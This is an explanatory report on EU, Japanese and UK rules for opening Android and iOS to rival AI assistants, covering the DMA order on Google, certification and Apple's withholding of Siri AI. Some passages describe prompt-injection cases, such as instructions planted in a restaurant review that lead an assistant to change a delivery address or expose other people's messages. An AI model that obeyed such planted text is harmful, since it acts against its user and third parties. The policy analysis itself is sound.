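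Whittaker also wants ways to block third-party assistants such as Meta's Muse, which encourages users to grant it broad permissions during setup. She objects that many of these assistants rely on accessibility settings meant for disabled people.

Signal's strongest argument concerns the other people in a conversation. A user can consent to an assistant that reads the screen, but the people whose messages appear there haven't been asked. Prompt injection makes this worse, since an attacker who hijacks the user's assistant could access those messages without compromising the other people's phones.

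Google and Apple respond to such concerns by pointing to user control and sealed processing. Google says that users decide in settings, on permission screens or by their own actions whether to share data with Gemini, and that systems such as Private AI Compute protect sensitive information. Whittaker argues that even with sealed processing, the companies still decide how much privacy people get. But Whittaker is cautiously optimistic, and reports that some operating system makers, including Google and Apple, are discussing the problem with Signal.

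*Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that, before Signal's announcement, Apple had already let users exclude individual apps from Siri AI in iOS 27.2. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group where Klosowski works, had campaigned for this after finding Apple's earlier settings confusing. Signal wants developers to be able to exclude their apps too, so that the protection is on from the start.

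A default block seems reasonable for private messages. Someone who wants a summary of a long chat can turn it off with little trouble, and it protects the many people who will never open the settings page. The general opt-out for developers is harder to judge. A bank or a messaging app could use it to protect its customers, but a food-delivery company could use it to keep customers looking at its promotions, and Android could not easily distinguish the two motives.

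## The European Union's order that Google open Android to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give other companies' assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. Google must open most of the features by 1 August 2027. It may check that an assistant is safe before giving it access to the most sensitive ones. Google says these checks are too weak to protect people, while a competition scholar argues that they give Google back much of its control over rivals.

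### The duty to share system features

The order is based on the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, which regulates large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The law calls the companies that run these platforms gatekeepers. The European Commission designated Android under the DMA in September 2023, along with Google Search, Google Play, YouTube and several other Google services. Google has had to comply with the DMA since 7 March 2024, according to the Commission's press release on the order, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

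Under Article 6(7) of the DMA, if a gatekeeper's own services can use a hardware or software feature that the operating system controls, the gatekeeper must let outside developers use it too, free of charge and just as effectively. The law calls this interoperability. For example, since Google's assistant can use the audio chip that listens for "Hey Google", other assistants should be able to use it as well.

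The Commission doesn't have to prove that closing a feature harmed competition. In its view, EU lawmakers deliberately ruled out that kind of case-by-case inquiry when they wrote the DMA. In the US search case, by contrast, the government first had to show that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

Article 6(7)'s one exception lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to keep interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, assistant or other features, but the gatekeeper has to justify them. A ban on all outside wake words would probably fail this test if Android could protect users equally well by running other companies' detection models in its isolated process.

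### How the Commission read the exception for Apple

Gatekeepers usually cite security to justify keeping features closed, so it matters a great deal what "integrity" includes. The Commission read the word narrowly in March 2025, when it told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones. Alba Ribera Martínez, the competition scholar who wrote Wolters Kluwer's analysis of the Google order, quotes the main passages of the Apple decision.

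According to the Commission, the legislators considered cyber security and the protection of users' data as possible justifications for restricting access, but settled on integrity alone. A gatekeeper also can't restrict other companies merely by claiming that outsiders can't be trusted, since trust is a subjective judgment that nobody else can verify. It also can't choose which companies, apps or uses benefit from the access.

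Applied strictly, this reading would defeat Google's argument that other companies lack its incentives to protect people's phones, because that argument is about trust. Google could more easily defend a technical limit that treats every app alike, such as the isolated process for wake words, because outsiders can check what the limit does.

### From the opening of the case to the order

The Commission opened the Google case on 27 January 2026 through specification proceedings, which spell out how a gatekeeper must carry out a duty it already has. According to MLex's *EU publishes decision on Google 'specifications' procedure* (2026), the Commission's published reasons were that the market for AI services should stay open and that outside companies needed more clarity about equal access to Android.

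The Commission had six months to finish. It sent Google draft measures on 27 April and invited public comments until 13 May. It asked whether the measures would work, whether anything was missing, whether outside companies could build on them and whether the timetable was realistic. The *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* says that the Commission would not publish the responses but would show them to Google so that it could answer them. This is fair to Google, but a small developer that depends on Google Play may hesitate to criticize the company in a response it will read.

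Apple published its own response, objecting in part that voice-activated assistants could record people by accident. Scott Morton, by contrast, called the draft "a substantive and well-targeted intervention".

The Commission issued its final decision eleven days before the deadline. On the same day, it issued a separate decision on sharing Google Search data, which AI chatbots with search functions are also eligible to receive.

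Specification decisions are legally binding, but the procedure cannot end in a fine because it doesn't examine whether the gatekeeper has broken the law. To impose a fine, the Commission would need a separate non-compliance case. On 23 July, a week after the Android order, it fined Google a total of €890 million in such cases for favoring its own services in Search and for restricting how businesses on Google Play direct customers to other, often cheaper, places to buy, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

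### The eleven features

The European Commission lists these features under the four stages of an assistant's work. Google may require certification for five of them.

| Stage | Feature | What outside assistants should get | Certification allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | A gesture that now opens only Google's tools | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake-word detection | Their own wake words, even with the screen off or the phone saving battery | No |
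| Context | Central access to apps' data on the phone | The same search across apps that Google has through AppSearch | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | The data, processing and screen space needed for unprompted suggestions like Magic Cue's | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | The continuous stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Action | Structured on-device integration | Calls to functions that apps declare, for example through AppFunctions | Yes |
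| Action | Screen automation | Operation of other apps on a hidden screen, as with Computer Control | Yes |
| Action | System integration | Control of settings such as brightness, Bluetooth and do not disturb | Yes |
| Computing resources | System-level on-device models | Gemini Nano, with the same performance Google's services get | No |
| Computing resources | On-device model implementation | Their own models, run under the same conditions as Google's | No |
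| Computing resources | Background execution | The same rules for background work as Google's apps | No |

Structured integration requires Google to make eight of its own apps available to outside assistants, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages. An assistant could add a dinner to the user's Google Calendar through the operating system, without the user connecting an account. Other developers can still decide whether to declare functions.

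The duty to share on-device models is narrower. It covers models that are part of Android, already on the phone and already open to outside developers, so it doesn't seem to apply to a model that Google reserves for its own services. Outside companies can install their own models instead and share them with other apps. According to Wolters Kluwer, these companies still won't get functions that are available only to internal parts of the operating system. The value of the right to install models will therefore depend partly on what Google counts as internal.

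The Commission lists eleven features in the final order, while Ribera Martínez counts twelve. The April draft had thirteen. One of them, proactive suggestions, is no longer a separate feature, though outside assistants can still offer such suggestions under context-aware intelligence. The counts differ because of another draft feature, integration with Google's own services. Ribera Martínez treats it as surviving under a new name, "features for access to resources". The Commission uses that name for the whole fourth group and puts access to Google's apps under structured integration.

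### General rules and dates

Google may not charge for access to any feature. It must open the features on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and it must implement the order itself rather than leave the work to those manufacturers. It must also supply complete documentation, let developers test the features before release and help them with technical problems.

Rival assistants' access must be as effective as Google's own, without unnecessary settings or extra steps for the user. Google also can't require an assistant to be the phone's default to get this access. That rule would change Computer Control, which Android currently reserves for the app that holds the assistant role. Someone could keep Gemini as the default and still let ChatGPT order groceries. Home Assistant users could say "Okay Nabu" to control their lights and still open Gemini with the power button.

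When Google adds a function to one of the eleven features for its own services, it must offer that function to others at the same time. For new features, the Commission relies on the general duty in Article 6(7) and might have to start another procedure if Google resists.

Manufacturers can still change Android, install apps before sale and charge for the default position, as long as they don't obstruct access. Samsung could therefore go on selling the default to Google. But a preinstallation deal would be worth less to an assistant's maker, because an app from the store could get the same capabilities in the EU. The Commission also says phones won't become more expensive, because it requires nothing that a device can't already do. For example, a cheap phone without a wake-word chip doesn't have to add one.

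Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and consult outside companies and the Commission on them. It must publish the final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May 2027. Most of the features are due in Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027. Google has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Until then, a user may have to choose one company's wake word.

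The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027. The later dates give Google more time to build the features properly, but they also give Gemini several more months with little competition in carrying out tasks. The Commission describes Gemini as uniquely placed to become the leading AI service on mobile devices.

### Certification for the five restricted features

An assistant's maker can apply to Google or to an independent certifier for certification. The Commission requires an answer within four weeks. Google writes the terms, which must be objective and non-discriminatory and may cover privacy, security and integrity, but it can't add commercial conditions. Apps that aren't AI services can ask for access through a separate process.

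Ribera Martínez quotes some of the conditions that the decision allows. The assistant must be able to work out what the user wants and act on it autonomously, and it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection. Its maker must keep up with new weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for testing how well the assistant resists them.

An assistant that fails certification would still gain some abilities from the order. During the dinner errand, it could hear its name across the kitchen with the phone's screen off and run its own model on the phone. But it couldn't search the delivery app's past orders through the central index, send Anna's message through a declared function or operate the delivery app on a hidden screen. Wolters Kluwer similarly argues that the restricted features are almost exactly the ones that would most help a rival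 compete.

Prompt injection will make the terms hard to write. If Google demanded near-perfect resistance to it, probably no current assistant, including Gemini, would pass. Because the terms must not discriminate, a rival rejected for failing to resist certain attacks could reasonably ask how Gemini performs against them.

Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant. According to Wolters Kluwer, it needs "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause immediate harm to users. This new power may not address Apple's complaint about the April draft, which concerned misuse of on-device models, because those models are not among the restricted features.

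### Whether the order weakens security

The Standard's *Google required to open up to AI search engine rivals* quotes Google lawyer Kent Walker as saying that the company had repeatedly offered solutions that would protect users and meet the DMA's goals. Three weeks later, Kleidermacher and Liderman acknowledged that the Commission had made progress since the draft, including by allowing certification. Their remaining objections are more specific than the claim that outsiders are less trustworthy.

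One gap is that ambient data requires no certification, so any app could ask for it. The Commission responds that outside services will face the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google does. That seems insufficient, because a consent dialog doesn't replace the protected environment in which Android's own services handle this data. It is also odd that Google can require certification for an app that changes the screen's brightness but not for one that records the room all day. Google might still be able to use the integrity exception to require the protected environment for every app, which would make the gap much smaller.

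Kleidermacher and Liderman also say that the Commission requires a way for users to bypass certification and give any app access even to screen automation. The Commission says that users will always be able to consent to access for the assistants they install, which may refer to the same mechanism. Scammers do talk people through settings menus over the phone, so the risk that they would exploit a bypass is realistic. A bypass would add to an existing danger, since users can already give an app from outside the store similar power by turning on its accessibility service. It would also preserve some choice for people who want a small developer's assistant that lacks certification. The effect of a bypass will depend largely on how many warnings Google may show before the user can grant access.

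The third complaint is that an app could gain access through outside certifiers "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers", as Kleidermacher and Liderman write. But as Ribera Martínez reads the decision, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google may mean only that it can't review each application before a certifier accepts it, but the power to revoke certifications still gives it much of what it says it needs.

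Google also sees a conflict with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of digital products to design them securely from the start. DEKRA, a testing company whose cybersecurity director signed the post, argues that this law aims to minimize a device's exposure while the DMA increases it. The Commission responds that the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's data protection law continue to apply in full, but this doesn't tell a phone maker what to do if the laws conflict over a particular feature. The shortage of technical standards makes this harder. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI only in December 2025, and that these don't yet address the specific risks of assistants that act for users.

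Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, rejected Google's warnings the day after the decision, telling reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of the data they share (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*). She may have been referring mainly to search data, which was Google's greatest concern in its statement on both decisions.

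### Whether certification returns control to Google

Ribera Martínez thinks the Commission conceded too much. Under the 2025 Apple decision, a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from Article 6(7) or refuse access on security or privacy grounds. The Google order lets a gatekeeper assess each applicant on privacy and security, among other things. Ribera Martínez calls this a blatant contradiction.

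Ribera Martínez thinks it more likely that the Commission considers assistants riskier than headphones or watches. That is a good reason to treat them differently, since instructions planted in a restaurant review could hijack an assistant but not a pair of headphones. But the Commission would still have to explain how this fits its narrow definition of integrity, or admit that it has changed its mind.

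A more practical problem is that the conditions are vague. The Commission can easily check whether Google has published a particular programming interface (API), but checking whether Google was right to find an assistant inadequately hardened is much harder and would need expert review in each case. Ribera Martínez points out that the decision also doesn't specify how strong the "consistent body of evidence" for a suspension must be, and that Google's automatic systems for detecting abusive apps have wrongly blocked apps before. The independent certifiers should limit this risk if they are willing to disagree with the company that approved them.

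Other wording in the order became looser between April and July. The draft would have required Google to create or open an API for registering wake-word models, while the final version requires only that outside apps be able to register one. Outside developers can test a documented API themselves, but checking a general promise of equal ability takes more time and staff because it means comparing how well a rival's assistant and Gemini work.

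The looser wording has some advantages, however. Google repeatedly changed the rule for who may call AppFunctions while it was building the system. An order tied to one interface could have gone out of date before it took effect, and Google might have complied by providing an interface that worked badly. The European Commission says that it deliberately left the technical method open and will monitor the results over the next two years, with regular reports from Google.

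The public will see few of those reports. The draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all of them, including the monthly ones. The order now requires one only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Ribera Martínez sees this as a loss, because competitors who could follow Google's progress would spot problems early and complain. Publishing more of the reports would be an easy improvement, since the Commission can request publishable versions at any time.

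### Holding features back from Europe

Google could also provide equal access by reducing Gemini's. *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, describes several possible outcomes. In one, rival assistants use the new access responsibly and nothing goes wrong. In another, Google removes Gemini's system integration in the EU and leaves it with the access of an ordinary app. In every case, the post predicts that new AI features for Android will reach the EU late or never, because Google would need to support outside assistants from the first day.

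Google seems unlikely to remove Gemini's integration, since about 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices and Google would give up its advantage with all of them. Delaying features in the EU is more plausible. Google added no EU country when it extended Gemini's screen automation in November 2026, and Magic Cue had reached only one EU country by spring that year. Google may have had other reasons, such as language support, and Magic Cue launched before the order. Apple has already kept Siri AI out of the EU because of its own dispute with the Commission.

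A delay would leave Europeans with weaker assistants for a while, which is a drawback of the order. The delay would also keep Gemini from building a lead in the EU before its rivals can compete.

### Google's court challenge

Google challenged the Android decision at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg on 28 September 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Google Ireland and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are asking the court to annul the decision in full or in part (case T-639/26). Sood reported that Google was also challenging the search-data decision. The public argument Sood quotes from Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, was about the privacy of people's searches, not about assistants.

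Challenging a Commission decision in court doesn't suspend it, so Google has to keep preparing to comply unless the court suspends the decision. Such cases often take more than a year, and the main deadline is ten months after the filing. Google may therefore have to open Android before it knows whether the order is lawful. If Google later won, it could in principle close the features again, after other companies had built products on them.

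The Commission's full reasoning would make Google's chances easier to judge. MLex's *EU gives Google DMA specifications on search, interoperability* (2026) reports that a provisional public version of the decision came out on 16 July. But Ribera Martínez, who analyzed a 32-page document of measures six days later, wrote that the reasoning behind them had yet to appear. The Commission has promised to publish both. The reasoning should show how the Commission reconciled certification with its reading of integrity in the Apple case, and why it left ambient data off the restricted list.

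## Apple's dispute with the European Commission, and the rules in Japan and the United Kingdom

The order on Android binds only Google, but it is based on Article 6(7) of the DMA, which also covers the iPhone. The Commission has not ordered Apple to open particular features to outside assistants. Apple has kept its new assistant off iPhones and iPads in the EU and blames the DMA, while the Commission says the choice was Apple's alone. Japan and the United Kingdom also have laws aimed at opening up phones, and Apple has not withheld the assistant in either country.

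### What Apple withheld

Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and announced the same day that it would not come to the EU with iOS 27 or iPadOS 27. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple says that as soon as Siri AI was available in the EU, it would have to give any other assistant direct access to users' private data and the power to control other apps. By this account, Apple would have to share Siri AI's abilities to act in apps and answer questions about what is on the screen.

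The delay also covers new writing tools, a Siri mode in the iPhone's camera and the app for revisiting old conversations. Apple Watch owners in the EU can't use Siri AI either, because Siri AI on the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it. Developers in the EU can't test the new features for their iPhone apps, so a delivery company in Amsterdam can't try out an ordering action with Siri AI on an iPhone, as a competitor in New York can.

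Apple bases its case on security, arguing that the Commission's reading of the law would let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing control. Siri AI builds an index of a person's communications and data. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, suggested to the French site Numerama that advertisers would use AI to get at that data if they could, in remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. Such an index is more attractive to advertisers than any single app's files, although an advertiser would still have to persuade people to install its assistant and agree to the access, and EU data protection law would still apply.

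### What the Trusted System Agent would do

Apple says it offered the Commission the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use "the same features and capabilities as Siri AI". Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) describes Apple's proposal as protecting privacy by limiting the data that assistants could reach. The two descriptions are consistent only if Siri AI is subject to the same limits. Apple has not published a technical design, so any further detail has to be inferred from the idea of an intermediary.

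To find the user's usual dinner this way, ChatGPT would request recent food orders from the intermediary, which would check the user's permission, search the iPhone's index and return two or three receipts instead of the whole index. To place the order, ChatGPT would send the intermediary a request to run the delivery app's ordering action. The intermediary could then show the dish, price and address in a window that ChatGPT can't alter, and wait for the user to approve.

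This would solve several problems. No assistant could copy years of messages at once. Payment confirmations would no longer depend on how well each company had built its own, which is a weakness of Gemini's internal safeguards. Apple could keep one record of what every assistant did, hide sensitive apps from all of them and cut off any that misbehaved.

The intermediary would not solve prompt injection. If a planted instruction in a restaurant review led ChatGPT to change the delivery address, the intermediary would receive an ordinary order from an approved assistant. The user might or might not notice the address in the confirmation window. Siri AI has the same problem. The intermediary also could not control what happens to the receipts once they reach OpenAI's servers. It could only return fewer of them, which would make ChatGPT worse at the job.

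The intermediary would also put Apple between its rivals and their users. Apple would decide which requests were too risky, and it could give new abilities to Siri first. If Siri AI's own requests passed through the same component, Apple would have a reason to build it well, because a slow or overly restrictive intermediary would hurt Apple's product as much as its rivals'. This arrangement is plausible, since Apple's software already decides what personal data the models behind Siri AI receive. If Siri AI had a faster private route, it is hard to see how the intermediary could meet the DMA's requirement of equally effective access.

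### Eighteen months

The timetable caused at least as much trouble as the design. Apple planned to launch Siri AI in the EU and roll out the intermediary gradually over 18 months. If the 18 months began with the release of iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, rivals would have waited until March 2028 for full access. Apple hasn't said which features they would have received before then.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered the next day that Apple had only asked for an exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He compared the Commission to a police officer, who would not exempt a driver from the speed limit. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* states that nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from launching new products, that an exemption of 18 months or more would be illegal, and that such an exemption might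 have entrenched Apple's position in a young market.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) does not prohibit Apple from launching Siri AI, but it requires Apple to give others equivalent access if it does. A gatekeeper that breaks the DMA risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, so a company that can't or won't open its system in time has a strong reason to delay its launch.

The worry about Siri's head start is reasonable, because people who have spent a year and a half giving it access to their apps and getting used to it won't easily start again with another assistant. But reviewers rate Siri AI's models below the competition, and ChatGPT became popular without being built into phones. The Commission says only that entrenchment "might" have followed, and the DMA doesn't require it to prove more.

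The refusal looks less clear-cut beside the treatment of Google, which is in practice similar to what Apple asked for. Google has until August 2027, a little over a year after the decision, to open most of the Android features in its order, and until August 2028 at the latest for simultaneous wake words. Gemini stays on sale in the EU in the meantime, with its exclusive access.

Gemini, though, was already on European phones when the Commission opened its case on Google, while Apple wanted approval to create a new imbalance. Google's dates are also part of a binding decision that lists features, and Google could still face a separate case over whether it has complied. Even so, the comparison suggests a way out of the dispute, in which the Commission would open specification proceedings on Siri AI and set dates for Apple as it did for Google. Its two earlier specification proceedings on Apple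 concerned connected devices and how Apple handles developers' requests for access.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Apple and the Commission agree that they talked for some time and that the Commission refused Apple's request for 18 months. They disagree about whether Apple offered anything else. Apple says regulators accepted none of its proposed solutions. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reports Apple's view that its proposal met the access duty while preserving privacy, and that the Commission rejected the proposal without engaging with it. The Commission says that, beyond the exemption, Apple developed no "concrete proposal for interoperability that would comply with the DMA".

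Apple may well have described an intermediary, and the Commission may have judged that a description with a delivery date 18 months away didn't comply, in which case neither side would be lying. The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports Regnier's version similarly, saying that Brussels turned down the request for an exemption but never blocked Siri AI itself.

Apple's written proposals would settle most of this, but neither side has published them or the Commission's replies. Apple's account would look much stronger if the proposals listed features, data and dates for each stage, and the Commission's would if they contained little more than the name and the principle. The replies would show whether the Commission gave reasons and whether it suggested a shorter phase-in. Outsiders can request Commission documents under EU law, but the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial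 interests. Apple could release its own proposals at any time, apart from details that would help attackers.

Pixel Envy, drawing on Numerama's interview, reports that Apple had no engineers working on opening Siri AI to competitors. This is slight evidence against the idea that Apple had a solution ready to build, but it might only mean that Apple stopped work after the Commission said no.

Apple and the Commission also disagree about what the law requires. Apple describes "nearly unlimited access" for any AI system, while the Commission describes access equivalent to Siri's, subject to the user's consent. The Google order of July 2026 is closer to the Commission's description, because it lets Google require certification before an assistant can search apps' data or operate other apps. Apple was writing in June, when only the April draft was public, and Google's own security staff considered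 certification an improvement on that draft. Apple's account of the Commission's position therefore now looks out of date. Its complaint still fits one feature, the continuous stream from the microphone and screen, for which the order does not let Google require certification.

Apple also has reasons to blame the DMA that have little to do with Siri. In its September 2025 submission to the first review of the law, Apple (2025) recommended repealing the DMA or, failing that, moving enforcement from the Commission to an independent agency. Apple can strengthen its case by pointing to a popular feature that Europeans can't have. The Commission doesn't want other gatekeepers to conclude that they can launch first and comply later.

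Apple has reversed course under similar pressure before. In February 2024 it announced that it would remove home screen web apps, websites that behave like installed apps, from iPhones in the EU. It said the DMA would require an entirely new architecture to keep them secure. After discussions with the Commission, it dropped the plan on 1 March. This is only a limited precedent for Siri AI, because Apple could keep web apps by leaving iOS as it was, but would have to build something to open Siri AI's access.

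### Siri AI on the Mac

*Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac because macOS is not a designated gatekeeper system. The Commission's designations cover iOS, iPadOS, the App Store and the Safari browser, so Apple can give Siri AI deep access to a Mac without having to give rivals the same access.

Mac owners can already use the system settings to let an app from any developer, including an AI assistant, record the screen, press buttons in other apps and read most of the computer's files. The developer doesn't need a deal with Apple or a place on an approved list. Pixel Envy questions Apple's security argument because Apple is launching Siri AI on the Mac, where other companies' software has long had this access.

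The comparison does weaken one part of Apple's case. After a warning, Apple lets customers choose to run a powerful outside assistant alongside Siri AI on the same computer, which is roughly the arrangement it calls too dangerous for the iPhone. If consent is an acceptable safeguard on a computer that holds someone's tax returns and email, Apple has to explain why it isn't enough on a phone.

The comparison with the Mac doesn't show that Apple is being inconsistent about Siri AI itself. Apple objects to a duty to share Siri's access, a duty that doesn't apply on the Mac, and it never claimed that Siri AI was unsafe in Europe. The freedom rivals have on the Mac also doesn't include Siri's own index or its connections to apps, which they would gain on the iPhone.

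Phones also differ from Macs in ways that matter when one app can control others. People carry their phones all day, and a phone has a microphone and a location receiver. It receives the codes that banks send to confirm payments, and scammers can call its owner and talk them through changing the settings. Many iPhone owners have never had to judge a request to control other apps, because no iPhone app can make one. Apple doesn't regard the Mac as a model for the iPhone. Craig Federighi, its software chief, testified in Epic Games' lawsuit against the company in 2021 that the amount of malware on the Mac was unacceptable. His testimony supported Apple's defense of its control of the App Store, but malware on the Mac is a real problem.

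Apple allows outside assistants on the Mac, so a ban isn't the only arrangement it can accept. That doesn't show that the Mac's permissions would be safe on several hundred million phones. The certification in the Google order is stricter than the Mac's rules and looser than the iPhone's, and Apple hasn't explained publicly why a similar certification couldn't work for Siri AI.

### The talks since the summer

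The public dispute soon eased. On 30 June Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. The Commission called the talks "constructive" (Reuters, *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*), and MacRumors (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that work was continuing. Still, Apple released iOS 27 in September without Siri AI for the EU.

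In early October, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg thought Siri AI would reach the EU in about five months at best, or around March 2027. He also suspected that Apple was counting on unhappy customers to pressure the Commission (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). He pointed to the earlier Apple Intelligence features, which also reached the EU late. The motive is a well-informed journalist's guess, and Apple hasn't confirmed it.

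In June Apple accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively, but on 13 October it added a sentence to the small print of that day's announcements stating that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). The same small print excluded the EU from sales of HomeView, Apple's new tablet with a speaker, so the dispute may now be reducing Apple's hardware sales as well as damaging its goodwill.

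The newest report, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), published on 2 November, is also the most thinly sourced. It says the podcast host Malte Kirchner heard on the sidelines of an Apple event that the mood was more optimistic than the footnote suggested. The site attributes the optimism to a settlement between Apple and the EU over alternative app stores, and guesses that Siri AI will arrive in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5.

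The same article suggests that Apple blamed the EU partly because Siri AI was unfinished and lacked many languages. That probably isn't the main reason, because Apple gave the same unfinished assistant to Mac owners in the EU, who speak the same languages as iPhone owners there. A spring launch would hurt Europeans less than the length of the delay suggests, because Apple won't accept apps with the new custom Siri actions into the App Store until spring 2027.

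Outside assistants in the EU have gained no new access on the iPhone during the talks. Apple avoids sharing Siri AI's new access by holding the product back, but it must still share features the older Siri already uses, such as the side button. The Commission could pursue those features without waiting for Siri AI, and could use Japan's approach to the side button as a model.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

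| | Duty to open iOS features | What outside assistants have gained on the iPhone | Siri AI on the iPhone |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | General, with an exception for the system's integrity | Nothing specific to assistants | Withheld |
| Japan | General, with exceptions that include security and privacy | The side button can start them | Not withheld |
| United Kingdom | None until the regulator sets one | A route for requesting access | Not withheld |

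Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act took full effect on 18 December 2025 and applies to Apple and Google. Like Article 6(7) of the DMA, it bars them from preventing other companies from using the operating system's features as effectively as their own services do. But the Japanese law expressly allows restrictions that are necessary for cybersecurity, users' privacy or the protection of minors, if no milder measure would do. The DMA's exception for interoperability mentions only integrity, which the Commission interprets narrowly.

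For voice assistants, the visible result is that iPhone users in Japan can assign the side button to another company's app. Apple could allow this without an intermediary because pressing the button gives the app no information about the user. Apple did not open up features that were harder to share, such as wake words and the iPhone's index.

Apple has launched Siri AI in Japan, under a duty that resembles the European one, without giving other companies' assistants the same deep access. Either Apple believes the privacy exception protects it, or it expects the Japan Fair Trade Commission, which enforces the law, to be less demanding than the European Commission. The Japanese regulator could still ask for more. But if the wording of the exception explains the difference between Japan and the EU, Apple's dispute with the EU is more about who may cite privacy as a reason to refuse access than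 about whether to open the phone.

The UK has moved more slowly. On 22 October 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority designated Apple and Google as having "strategic market status" in mobile platforms for five years. Unlike a DMA designation, this status imposes no duties by itself, but it lets the regulator impose requirements one at a time, after consulting on each. Apple could therefore bring Siri AI to British iPhones without first opening any iOS features to competitors.

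In February 2026 the regulator set out commitments it proposed to accept from both companies instead of imposing formal requirements. Most concerned the app stores, such as fair review of apps. Apple's also covered interoperability. Developers would get a clearer way to request access to features of iOS and iPadOS, and Apple would consider the requests fairly. An assistant's maker could use this route to ask for access to the side button or a wake word. Apple could still refuse, and the maker would then have to persuade the regulator to impose a requirement, which is a weak position for a start-up. Siri AI is available to iPhone owners in the United Kingdom but not yet to those in Ireland or France.
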